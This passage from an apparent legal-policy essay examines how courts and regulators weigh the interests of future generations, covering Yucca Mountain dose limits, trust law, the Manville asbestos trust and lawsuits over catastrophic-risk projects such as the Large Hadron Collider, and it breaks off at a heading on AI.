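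None of this settled whether discounting children's futures is constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *G. B. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* lists the case as closed on the day of the appeal ruling.

The argument about video games has some force for a twelve-year-old, who gets cheap energy now as well as damage later. It would have no force for someone born in 2080, who consumes nothing today, but people born in 2080 were not before the court and could not have been.

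The remedy the young people wanted, a discount rate of zero, was also too broad. It would rule out discounting for economic growth as well as for pure time preference. It would also imply that a measure saving ten dollars a year forever is worth any sum, and that every generation must sacrifice nearly everything for its successors, who would owe the same to theirs. A narrower claim, that an agency may discount later people's money but may not discount their lives or health merely because they come later, would have avoided both problems, though it would still have failed on standing.

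### Ten thousand years under Yucca Mountain

Discounting does not work over the lifetime of nuclear waste. At 2 per cent, the death of everyone on Earth in 10,000 years would count as a tiny fraction of one death today, so discounting could not justify spending even a dollar to keep a waste store sealed that long. Nuclear waste regulators instead limit the yearly radiation dose that a person living near the store may receive, and they do not discount future doses. The dispute is about how long the limit applies.

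In 1987 Congress picked Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate site for America's spent nuclear fuel. Engineers planned to put up to 70,000 tonnes of waste in tunnels about 300 metres underground. The waste contains neptunium-237, which takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity. A 1992 law told the EPA to set safety standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government.

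The academy reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years or any other date. The highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, once the metal containers had failed and water had carried the waste to the wells. The academy thought the geology was predictable enough to assess for about a million years, and recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk within that period.

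The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Its 2001 rule required the Energy Department to show that, over that time, a hypothetical neighbour would receive no more than 15 millirem a year, less than a sixth of the dose a person gets outdoors there from rocks and cosmic rays. The neighbour is assumed to live about 18 kilometres south of the store and to eat, drink and farm as people in the area do now. Because the limit protects whoever lives there, it avoids most of the difficulties about harming people who do not exist yet. For later years, the department only had to calculate and publish the peak dose, and no limit applied to it.

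The agency defended its choice by pointing out that similar limits applied to other long-lived waste and in other countries, and that climate and human behaviour are hard to model so far ahead. It also argued that a shorter period makes engineers concentrate on what they can control.

Nevada and several environmental groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups, lived 18 miles from the mountain and feared for his community's groundwater. The waste might take thousands of years to reach it, but the judges held that he was already injured, and so had standing, because the government planned to bury the waste near his home. A living neighbour could thus bring a case that would mainly benefit people born long after his death.

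The judges struck down the 10,000-year limit because the statute required a standard "based upon" the academy's report, and the EPA had disregarded the report. They told the agency to issue a standard consistent with the report or ask Congress for permission to depart from it. They added that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons.

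The ruling did not depend on what one generation owes another. Nevada had also argued that the limit was arbitrary, but the judges did not need to decide that. In 1987 another appeals court had upheld a 10,000-year period in the EPA's general rules for nuclear waste, which no statute required to follow the academy's advice. The ruling protected people in the year 50,000 because of five words in an energy act, and Congress could have removed that protection by repealing them.

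### A looser limit for later people

In 2005 the EPA proposed a two-stage limit. It kept 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and proposed 350 after that, based on differences in natural radiation between places. Many commenters thought this was an odd way to decide how much radiation a waste store may add. The final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 100 millirem and applied it up to a million years after burial.

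A person in the year 10,001 may therefore receive nearly seven times the dose that the rule allows the year before. Radiation scientists commonly assume that each sievert (100,000 millirem) adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of a fatal cancer. On that assumption, a person exposed to 15 millirem a year for seventy years has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of dying from cancer caused by the radiation. At 100 millirem a year, the chance is about 1 in 290.

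One of the EPA's several reasons was uncertainty. In its own simplified model of the site, the range of projected doses grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 years and the time of the peak dose. The agency compared this to a small-scale map on which two neighbouring places merge into one. It saw little sense in calling a limit of 15 millirem more protective than one of 100 when nobody could tell the two doses apart so far ahead.

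This reasoning is weak. If the models cannot distinguish the two doses, that is a reason to doubt any promise about the distant future, whether of 100 or of 15. Wider uncertainty also makes very high doses more likely, which could as easily support a stricter limit. The German judges took that more cautious approach when they told parliament to take even indications of irreversible harm seriously.

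A better reason was that international experts recommend 100 millirem a year as the limit for the public today. The agency concluded that later people would get a level of protection that people accept for themselves now. But the international limit is meant to cover all artificial sources together, except medical treatment, and regulators normally allow any single source only part of it. Someone living near the store today would be entitled to the stricter limit of 15 millirem.

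The academy had described intergenerational equity as the principle that risks to later people should be "no greater than the risks that would be accepted today". It left the choice between this and other versions to social judgment. In making that judgment, the EPA did not question that there is an obligation to later people, but it found no consensus on what the obligation is, how long it lasts or whether it changes with time.

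One attempt at an answer was already available. In 1997 the National Academy of Public Administration, a body of experts on government that is separate from the science academy, had proposed four principles in a report for the Energy Department:

- **Trustee.** Each generation is a trustee for the interests of those that follow.
- **Sustainability.** No generation should deprive later ones of the chance of a quality of life comparable to its own.
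- **Chain of obligation.** Each generation's first duty is to the living and to those who come next, and concrete hazards in the near term take priority over hypothetical ones far away.
- **Precaution.** Nobody should take an action that carries a realistic threat of irreversible or catastrophic harm without a compelling need to benefit present or later people.

The two-stage limit fits the chain of obligation well. People in the next few hundred generations get the strict standard, and those beyond get a looser one that the agency believes would not affect their quality of life. The chain of obligation is attractive because it asks each generation to do what it can foresee and control. It treats distant people as no less important, and puts nearer people first only because we know more about how to help them and because they can look after those further off.

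However, the principle assumes that each generation can pass its knowledge and duties to the next, whereas a sealed waste store is supposed to work without anyone's attention. The EPA itself acknowledged that the store might keep the waste in for hundreds of generations who did not know it was there, and then be most dangerous to people equally unaware of it. Nobody in between would be able to correct a mistake. The precautionary principle suits that situation better, and would favour the stricter limit throughout unless someone showed a compelling need for the looser one.

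A million years is also a cut-off date, but the reasons for it are mostly practical. The nearest significant fault moves about a fiftieth of a millimetre a year, or 20 centimetres in 10,000 years and 20 metres in a million. The agency thought that after a million years the ground would have changed too much for anyone to calculate doses. It also wanted a fixed end so that people at licensing hearings would not argue endlessly about when the peak would come. This limit is much better than the EPA's earlier one of 10,000 years, because it stops the count when there is too little evidence to calculate doses, probably after most of the danger has appeared. The earlier limit would have stopped it before the worst doses arrived.

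No store has ever operated under the limits. The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, but the next administration abandoned the project, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011.

### Leaving the waste within reach

France has tried to preserve later generations' choices for longer. It plans to store nuclear waste about 500 metres down in clay near Bure, a village in the east of the country. French law requires the store, known as Cigéo, to be reversible for at least a hundred years, so that later generations can go on filling it, change the design, or take the waste out and do something else with it. Opponents argued that this was far too short, because once the store was shut, people would be unable to retrieve waste that was leaking into their groundwater. They said the law therefore sacrificed those people's interests to the present generation's.

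The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, ruled on the complaint on 27 October 2023. It relied on the Environment Charter of 2004, which is part of the constitution. The Charter's preamble says that choices made to meet present needs must not compromise the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Council held that parliament must therefore make sure, when it adopts measures that could do serious and lasting harm to the environment, that later generations can still meet their own needs, and must preserve their freedom to choose how.

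The Council then upheld the law because it considered the guarantees sufficient. Parliament had required a pilot phase before full operation and a public review of reversibility at least every five years, and only a new statute could authorise final closure.

The French duty resembles Brown Weiss's principle of options, because it protects later people's choice without requiring anyone to guess what they will want. It also has an advantage over a dose limit, which fixes today's view of acceptable risk for a million years, because a parliament in 2100 that has a better way to treat the waste can use it.

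But the waste will stay dangerous for many times longer than a century, and everyone born after the closure will have only the rock to protect them. The Council did not explain why a hundred years was enough. It had no standard for judging this, and it tends to leave such technical questions to parliament.

The obvious remedy, a much longer period of reversibility, would carry its own risk. Open tunnels need guards, pumps, repairs and money. In 1995 an international committee of nuclear regulators and waste agencies, cited by the EPA, concluded that stores needing surveillance pass on long-term responsibilities, which later societies may neglect. People in 2400 might prefer a sealed mine to an open one that their government had stopped paying for. Under the French law, a parliament that will probably sit in the middle of the next century has to choose between sealing the mine and keeping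 it open.

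## How does the law of trusts and bankruptcy treat beneficiaries who come later?

Judges were deciding how to divide property between present and later people long before anyone sued over the climate. Most of these cases concern trusts, in which one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of others. A typical will leaves a fund in trust for a widow and grandchildren. The widow, called the life tenant, receives the income until she dies, and then the grandchildren, some of whom may not be born yet, receive the capital.

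### Income now, capital later

The two sides want the trustee to invest differently. Suppose the fund holds $1 million in bonds that pay 6 per cent a year and never grow. The widow receives $60,000 a year, but if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the capital will buy less than half as much after 25 years. If the trustee buys shares in young companies that pay no dividends, the grandchildren may become rich while the widow receives no income from the trust. A trustee owes both sides a duty of impartiality, which rules out either extreme unless the person who made the will chose it. The trustee must consider both sides and have a reason for favouring one, but need not give them equal shares.

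Later beneficiaries find this duty hard to enforce. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), a family fund worth about £54,000 in 1922 had grown to only about £269,000 when the founder's granddaughter inherited it in 1986. She argued that competent investment would have made it more than £1 million. England's Court of Appeal agreed that the bank had misunderstood its powers and failed to review the investments regularly, but she lost because she could not prove that a prudent trustee would have done better.

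A life tenant who occupies land directly is subject to the older doctrine of waste. She may live in the house and farm the fields but may not ruin what the next owner will receive. Lord Barnard, after quarrelling with his son, sent workmen to strip the lead, iron, glass and doors from Raby Castle, which the son was to inherit. The family settlement excused Lord Barnard from ordinary liability for waste, but in 1716 the English Lord Chancellor stopped him and ordered him to repair the castle.

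Under the same doctrine, a life tenant may usually keep working a mine that was open when she took over the land but may not open a new one. This is a crude way to share a finite resource, since she can empty the open mine and owe the next owner nothing for the ore. The fund that India's Supreme Court ordered for Goa at least saves some of the money from each tonne sold.

### How long may the dead decide?

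The rule against perpetuities protects later generations by limiting how long people can control property after they die. Under the traditional English version, a gift in trust is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. A man making a will knows his children and perhaps his grandchildren, but he knows nothing about his descendants in 200 years, and the rule stops him from deciding what they may do with the property.

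Lawyers soon learned to lengthen the period by tying it to the lives of people likely to live long. One trust for the Cayzer family ends 21 years after the death of the last descendant of King George V who was alive on 28 February 1943, probably in about 2050. Since 2009 English law has allowed 125 years for new trusts, and many American states have abolished the rule or extended the period to several centuries. Limits on how long the dead can control property have therefore weakened in the same decades in which constitutions began to include more promises to future generations.

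### Consent for people who do not exist

If all the beneficiaries of a trust are adults, they can agree among themselves to change it, but unborn beneficiaries cannot consent. In the House of Lords' *Chapman and Others v. Chapman and Others* (1954), a family asked judges to approve a tax-saving change on behalf of children and unborn descendants, and the Lords held that judges had no general power to do so. Parliament gave judges that power in the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. A judge may now consent for children, for the unborn, and for people who might become beneficiaries later. The last group includes the "spectral spouse", a term Clements and Abass (2018) use in *Complete Equity and Trusts* for someone a beneficiary might one day marry. Except in one special kind of trust, the judge may approve a change only if it would benefit the person the judge is consenting for.

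Few changes are certain to benefit anyone. Suppose a grandmother of eighty receives the income from a £600,000 fund. When she dies, the capital goes to her son, or to his children if he has died before her. The family wants to divide the fund now to save tax, and offers the children £100,000 to give up their claim. If the son has a one in twenty chance of dying first, the claim is worth about £30,000 on average. The children will almost certainly gain, but if their father does die first, they will have given up £600,000 for £100,000.

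Judges accept such bargains. According to a case index, *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959) held that a court should accept, on a child's behalf, "a risk which an adult would be prepared to take". The Solicitors Journal reports that the judge in *Wright v Gater* (2011), a case about a child's inheritance, narrowed this to "minor risks". He also said that a change must bring a real benefit, not merely do no harm.

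The benefit need not be money. In *In Re Holt's Settlement* (1969), a mother believed that her children should settle into careers before they had enough income to live without working. The judge agreed and postponed the date when they would receive their shares. The mother's view was sensible, but the case shows how easily "benefit" can come to mean what an older generation thinks is good for a younger one.

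Each person must benefit, so large gains for some unborn beneficiaries cannot make up for another's loss. In 1965, in a different case called *Cohen*, a judge refused to approve a plan to divide a fund on a fixed date instead of at a life tenant's death. A child born after that date but before the death would have lost their whole interest in the fund and received nothing in return.

In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), the High Court applied this protection to a child who was very unlikely to be born. James Cayzer-Colvin, aged 55, had two adult daughters, and the trust gave an equal share to any further child born before the elder daughter turned 25. Her 25th birthday was less than five months after the judgment, so such a child would almost certainly have had to be conceived already. Under the existing terms, the child could have owned a share of the capital outright in about 2050, but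 the proposed terms offered only an income for life, in a trust that would now last 125 years.

The judge said that the court must assume the birth of this child, "however unlikely that may be". He then considered what would probably happen next. The father was giving up his own right to take a larger fund outright, which kept more money in the trust for his children, and both sisters had accepted the same loss of capital for themselves. The judge therefore found a benefit and approved the change.

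The judge gave the child's interests full weight even though the child would probably never exist, and considered probability only in predicting how a living child would fare. An expected-value calculation would also have discounted those interests by the chance that the child would never exist. The judge's approach protects possible people strongly, but it works only because the trust says exactly which possible people count. If policymakers had to satisfy every person who might conceivably be born, they could do nothing.

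Extensions like this one have become common. Law Journals' *A v B* describes a 2016 application to extend a family's trusts from the 2040s or 2050s to 2141. Unborn descendants may well gain, since the property would otherwise pass outright to living relatives who could spend it. But no one in these hearings represents people outside the family. The rule against perpetuities exists partly to protect them, by returning land and companies to owners who can sell them.

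The law does not always preserve a share for later beneficiaries. In a 2024 judgment on The National Archives website, a judge explained why a trustee could lawfully "in effect" eliminate the interests of minor and unborn beneficiaries. The judge wrote out the reasons so that those people could one day read them.

### The fund that was supposed to be enough

American judges faced the same conflict on a far larger scale over asbestos. Asbestos diseases are slow to appear, so a manufacturer owes money both to people who are already ill and to people who feel well now but will become ill later. Most of the second group are living adults, not future generations, but nobody can list them, and they do not know that they will have a claim.

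Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, went into bankruptcy in 1982. Under its reorganisation plan, a trust took over its asbestos debts in November 1988, relieving the company of them. The trust's founding document promised fair compensation to victims "whether presently known or unknown". The planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over several decades, at an average of $25,000, and had the trust pay each one in full, in order of filing.

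The trust had received more than 140,000 claims by March 1990. In 1989 alone it settled 14,000 claims for an average of over $40,000 each, or more than $560 million in total. It had started with $869 million in cash, insurance money and similar assets. Most of the rest of its wealth was in company shares and bonds payable over many years. In the summer of 1990 judges stopped nearly all payments except to people in desperate medical or financial need, and most victims then waited until 1995 for payment.

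Two courses remained, and the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995) compared them using the trust's projections up to 2049:

| | Full payment until the money runs out | An equal percentage for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 71,641 | 503,921 |
| People left with nothing | 432,280 | 0 |
| Total paid | $2.6 billion | $5.0 billion |

Paying equal percentages also produced more money in total, largely because the trust would spend far less on lawsuits and could sell its shares at a better time. The judges thought the share prices the trust had assumed made the settlement look too favourable, but with more cautious prices the settlement's advantage was still more than a billion dollars. They approved payments of 10 per cent. The trust planned to raise this to 13.6 per cent after a review in 1998 and to pay the difference to everyone it had already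 paid.

The increase never came. Lederer (2005), in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, testimony by the trust's chief financial officer, explains that a new wave of claims forced a cut to 5 per cent in 2001. A report by the research organisation RAND, *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), which asbestos defendants and insurers helped to fund, records a rise to 7.5 per cent in 2008. The consumer website Drugwatch lists 5.1 per cent for 2025. The table applies these rates to a claim worth $40,000:

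| Year | Share paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100% | $40,000 |
| 1995 | 10% | $4,000 |
| 2001 | 5% | $2,000 |
| 2008 | 7.5% | $3,000 |
| 2025 | 5.1% | $2,040 |

Paying the first claimants in full did real damage, but it was a secondary reason for the fall. The court expected about half a million claims worth some $21 billion, and the trust had begun with little more than $2 billion in assets. Even if it had paid nobody early, it could have covered only about a tenth of the total, or somewhat more with good investment returns. The larger mistake was the forecast, and because the trust paid claims in full in order of filing, that mistake gave a windfall to people who happened to fall ill, or hire a lawyer, first.

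In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker predicted about 45,000 claims by 2009, with an upper bound of 120,000, but warned that the total could pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed claims. Lawyers organised mass screenings, and about 573,000 people filed claims for illnesses other than cancer. Lederer concluded that forecasters should give more thought to outcomes that seem extreme. The 1993 forecast was also too low. By 2005, cancer claims had exceeded it by 77 per cent and other claims by 163 per cent.

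A trust can correct an underpayment more easily than an overpayment. When the trust raised its payment rate in 2008, it sent $334.5 million to about 225,000 people who had received only 5 per cent. It had no comparable way to recover money from people it had overpaid. A trustee who cannot predict how many claimants will come should therefore start low and make up the difference later. Some of the sick die before the extra payment arrives, and Lederer accepted that the trust had to rely on doubtful forecasts if it was to pay victims in their lifetimes. However, Austern (2002), a lawyer for the trust, testified that it had paid about 500,000 claimants and still held about $1.8 billion, two years after the date by which full payment would have emptied it.

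### Who bargains for people who are not yet ill?

Paying all victims the same percentage of their claims protects later victims only if someone insists on it. In 1992, a federal appeals court rejected the first attempt to rescue the Manville trust because groups with conflicting interests did not have their own representatives. The court later withdrew the part of that ruling that concerned the order of payment. Present and future claimants had separate lawyers in the renegotiated settlement.

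The Supreme Court turned this concern into a general rule for class actions, in which a few people sue or settle on behalf of many. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), twenty asbestos companies had agreed to a settlement covering everyone who had been exposed to their products and had not yet sued, possibly millions of people. It fixed payments for decades without adjusting them for inflation. The lawyers who negotiated it had separately settled their existing clients' cases. Justice Ginsburg explained that sick people want generous payments at once, while people who have only been exposed want a large fund that will keep its value. The Court held that the same representatives could not bargain for both groups.

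*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion that class members could not leave to sue on their own. Almost all the money came from insurers, and Fibreboard would have kept nearly all its net worth. The class's lawyers had also negotiated a settlement of about 45,000 existing cases, and full payment of those cases depended partly on the success of the larger deal. The Court again required separate lawyers for present and future claimants. Both rulings dealt with who must be represented, which judges can check without knowing how many people will fall ill, and neither set how much later victims should receive.

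Congress had already written a version of the Manville solution into bankruptcy law with section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, enacted in 1994. A company can move its asbestos debts into a trust and become immune from further asbestos suits, provided that the trust values and pays present and future claims in substantially the same way and the court appoints a representative for future claimants. The model spread quickly, and GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the congressional audit office, counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion in total.

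Later victims have a representative, whereas in public law the unborn rarely have anyone with standing to speak for them. A trust needs the representative's consent before changing its payment percentage or its rules for judging claims. In the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2002), the judges endorsed a new payment plan for the Manville trust that the representative had accepted, although they were not sure they had the authority to approve or reject it. The plan raised the value of claims for mesothelioma, the deadliest asbestos cancer, from $200,000 to $350,000 and tightened the tests for some weaker claims. Lederer reports a surge in filings before the old rules expired in October 2003. Announcing a restriction in advance can thus lead people to take more before it begins.

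Existing claimants still have most of the power. Three-quarters of them must approve a plan, and RAND points out that neither future claimants nor their representative can vote. In some bankruptcies, the company and the lawyers for existing claimants negotiate the whole plan before the company files, and the court appoints a representative for future claimants only afterward. Before its bankruptcy, the engineering company Combustion Engineering paid many claimants most of what it owed them but left a small part of each claim unpaid so that they could vote for the plan. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in 2004.

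A trust can treat claimants equally and still pay each of them only a small part of their claim. Across the trusts that RAND studied, the share paid on mesothelioma claims ranged from 1.1 per cent to 100 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent.

### Why the rules do not transfer easily

All these rules depend on facts that are missing when a government sets a climate target or licenses a waste store. The person who makes a will decides who the beneficiaries are and what each receives, and a judge enforces those choices. Asbestos victims' claims have a roughly known value because juries have awarded damages for the same diseases for decades. Nobody has defined the shares of people born in 2150, and there is no fund of known size for them to divide.

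A trust can handle a large number of later beneficiaries more easily than an unlimited number. The Manville trust found a workable method for paying hundreds of thousands of strangers, even though it misjudged how many there would be. But the exposure was mostly over, so the claims would eventually stop. If an unlimited number of generations must share a fixed stock of ore equally, each one's share is zero. The older rule for life tenants works better there, since each generation can spend the income and pass on the capital, but it requires a resource that yields income or a fund that replaces the resource.

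The rules also concern how to share something that will still exist, so they offer less help when the danger is losing all of it, as in an AI catastrophe. Trust law does have one relevant rule, the duty of prudence. A trustee who stakes the entire fund on a single venture will normally breach it, even if the odds are good and the average return high, because the beneficiaries could not recover from a loss.

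## What do courts do with a small or disputed chance of catastrophe?

A trustee who refuses to stake a whole fund on one venture usually has some idea of the odds from similar ventures. Judges who hear a claim against a new kind of reactor or experiment rarely have such a record. The disaster has never happened, experts disagree about whether it could, and if the court wrongly allows the project, there may be no one left to appeal.

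### Kalkar and the limits of practical reason

In December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial permit at Kalkar for a fast-breeder reactor, which can produce more plutonium than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and a state court doubted that parliament could leave such a momentous decision to a general licensing clause. The clause required a licensee to take every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, but it set no acceptable probability of an accident.

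The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges thought a fixed safety figure would soon fall behind the science, while the clause's open wording required officials to keep up with it. Officials had to keep the probability of an accident as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be.

The judges held that the state may license a reactor if, by the best current science, serious harm is practically impossible. They based this standard on "practical reason". What people learn from experience is only approximate, they reasoned, and any new event may correct it, so a rule against every conceivable harm would forbid almost all technology that needs a licence. The uncertainty that remains comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it. German lawyers call this the residual risk.

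The weakness of this standard is that "practically impossible" means only that today's experts can't see how the harm would happen. The judges partly made up for this by requiring the state to look for dangers early and to act if they became more probable. After the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, parliament reassessed nuclear power and voted by 513 to 79 to shut eight reactors at once and the rest by the end of 2022 (Kersten 2012, *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*). An ethics commission had told the government that the risks had not changed, but that more people now saw them as real. Kersten considers the reassessment lawful, because parliament may judge a known risk differently after a catastrophe elsewhere. He finds it odd, though, that parliament judged the risk too great for Germany but accepted it for another decade.

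The court let the Kalkar project continue, but politics and cost ended it before the reactor produced any power. The builders finished the reactor in 1985, the state government would not let them start it, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### Danger that must be imminent

Neighbours of Swiss reactors faced a much stricter test. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), ten people who lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected when the Swiss government extended the station's licence and allowed it to raise output by 10 per cent. They said the station had serious construction defects that nobody could repair. The government rejected their objections, and Swiss law gave them no appeal to a court. They asked the European judges only to recognise that they were entitled to a hearing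 before an independent court, not to close the station.

The judges held, by twelve votes to eight, that the right to a court did not apply. The neighbours had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a serious, specific and, "above all, imminent" danger, so the link between the licence and their physical safety was too remote.

Three years later, neighbours of another station, Beznau II, brought stronger evidence. A German research institute had reported that the plant's back-up systems lacked physical separation and protection from fire, and that the plant was more vulnerable to a plane crash than modern reactors. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the majority weighed this report against those of the Swiss safety inspectors and international missions, which had mostly praised the plant. They found no imminent danger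 and ruled against the neighbours by twelve votes to five. They also said each country should decide through its own democratic process how to regulate nuclear power. Swiss voters had rejected a nuclear phase-out in 1990.

The neighbours had to prove the danger before they could get a court to examine whether it existed. Judge Pettiti, who dissented in the first case, asked whether the local population would "first have to be irradiated". He pointed out that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to the people living closest to the station, to take at once in an accident. The five dissenters in the second case thought it virtually impossible to prove imminent danger at such plants, because nobody had foreseen the accidents that had happened.

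The dissenters had the better argument. The majority were right that voters should decide whether a country uses nuclear power at all. But as Judge Foighel observed in the first case, whether a particular station meets the conditions in the statute is a legal question, of a kind courts routinely answer. Requiring danger to be imminent also works poorly for accidents of this kind. The requirement makes sense when people can wait for clearer signs and still act in time, but a reactor accident may come with only hours of warning. The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* avoided this problem by treating dangers decades away as immediate.

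### An assumption of no leakage

American judges have usually asked instead whether the responsible agency considered the danger properly. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, drew up a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, so that its staff could add the same figures to the assessment of every new reactor. The table assumed that no waste would escape from a permanent store after it was sealed.

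No such store existed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), one critic of the assumption took it to mean there would be no effect on people for at least 250,000 years, while a defender called it one figure in a deliberately cautious table. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the figures hid the uncertainty behind them. A federal appeals court agreed in 1982 and struck down the rule.

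The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Justice O'Connor gave several reasons. The environmental statute required the commission to consider and disclose the effects of its decisions, but did not require any particular decision. The commission had acknowledged the uncertainty about waste storage and had overestimated other releases, for example by assuming that all the gases in the spent fuel would escape before sealing. Finally, the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where she said judges should defer most.

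The argument about overestimates is sound if the errors roughly cancel out, as they may for one reactor's share of the total. But gas that escapes before a repository is sealed reaches people living now, while waste that leaks later reaches people thousands of years from now, so overstating the first harm does nothing for those who suffer the second. The National Academy of Sciences later found that the worst doses at Yucca Mountain would come long after burial.

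Deference was easier to justify because the commission wasn't choosing a site or a design, and could examine both when someone applied to build a waste repository. The danger is that every later reactor licence relies on the same assumption, so waste builds up before anyone has checked whether an actual site and design would be safe.

### A black hole under Geneva

The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider concerned the possible destruction of the Earth. The collider, built by the European physics organisation CERN under the border between France and Switzerland, is a ring of magnets 27 kilometres around that drives particles into each other at close to the speed of light. Under some theories of gravity, such collisions could create microscopic black holes, and a few people feared that one might survive and swallow the Earth.

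Two of them, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii in March 2008. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) records that they also feared two other runaway reactions, one of which would turn the whole planet into a lump of "strange" matter. They argued that American agencies had helped to build the collider without preparing the environmental study that federal law requires for major federal actions. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and had no vote in CERN's council. The judge dismissed the case because that role did not give her jurisdiction, so she did not decide whether the collider was safe.

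The appeal failed on standing. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It also held that an American environmental study would not have stopped CERN, so the missing study had not caused "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth". Suing in Europe was no easier, because CERN is immune from suit in its member states, as MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) explains.

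The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) came closest to discussing the danger itself. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to levels older machines had already reached. She thought the planet had, in the worst case, less than five years left. On 18 February 2010 three judges refused to hear her complaint, but they explained in detail when the state must act on such a warning.

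The courts began with the sliding scale from *Kalkar*, under which the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability that obliges the state to act. A disaster of "apocalyptic" scale must be practically impossible according to current science. If experts are seriously discussing a way it could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions and stop anything it is doing that helps create the risk.

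Yet the complaint failed, because the judges also required a warning to make sense before the sliding scale applies to it. In their view, someone who warns of disaster

- must explain how the experiment could cause the harm, in a way that others can check independently;
- must deal with the evidence against the theory, and may not rest the case on general distrust of physics;
- may not simply demand that the state disprove the warning;
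- gains no exemption from these rules because the feared harm is enormous.

The woman had relied on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges concluded that she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). They distinguished her case from *Kalkar*, where everyone agreed that plutonium was deadly and the only dispute was whether engineers could contain it. They reasoned that if an unexplained warning were enough, anyone could block any research by inventing a disaster.

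Physicists gave several reasons not to fear the collider. It might not make black holes at all. If it did, they should evaporate at once, according to a theory of Stephen Hawking's. Cosmic rays with at least as much energy have also been striking the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years. This last argument is incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one from the collider might move slowly enough to stay. CERN's 2008 safety report therefore added that dense stars would stop even the fast ones, yet such stars still exist. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports a later German ruling that relied on this report and an earlier one from 2003.

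### How could a judge check the physicists?

No court examined those arguments in any depth. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asks in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a judge should have done if a claimant had got past the jurisdictional barriers. He thinks the usual methods fail, because a judge cannot follow the physics and must rely on experts, but nearly everyone who understands the collider belongs to the community that wants to run it. In *Uncertain Risks* (2021), he adds the deeper problem that the danger may depend on the facts of nature that the experiment is meant to discover.

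Weighing costs against benefits doesn't help much either. If a judge counted only the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 and valued each life at $10 million, the loss of all of them would come to $67 quadrillion. Even if stopping the collider wasted its whole construction cost of $5.84 billion, the judge should have stopped it for any chance of disaster above about one in 11 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of something unprecedented that precisely, so the result would depend on which number the judge believed. Counting future people would lower the threshold further, which raises the problem of tiny probabilities that philosophers have debated at length.

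A further difficulty is that experts can be wrong about their own arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues set this out in 2010, using the collider as their example. The total chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if this one does is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is mistaken and disaster follows is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument. The estimated risk is lower when several independent arguments would all have to fail, as with the collider, but a court would have to check that they really are independent.

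*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) concludes that courts "can and must" evaluate such risks all the same, using qualitative reasoning. When judges cannot assess the science itself, Johnson proposes that they examine the people and methods behind a safety claim. A judge can ask how settled the underlying theory is, how carefully the safety team worked, whether the organisation ignored warnings, and what its assessors stood to lose if the project stopped. CERN would have had difficulty with some of these questions, because its 2003 report relied heavily on the evaporation of black holes, which nobody has ever observed, and the argument from dense stars came only five years later.

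This remedy is practical because judges routinely assess witnesses' interests and organisations' carelessness. But people with a stake in the outcome are often right, and a badly run safety review may still reach a true conclusion. Evidence of bias is therefore a good reason to order a new, independent review before a project continues, but not to ban the project permanently.

### AI and the low bar

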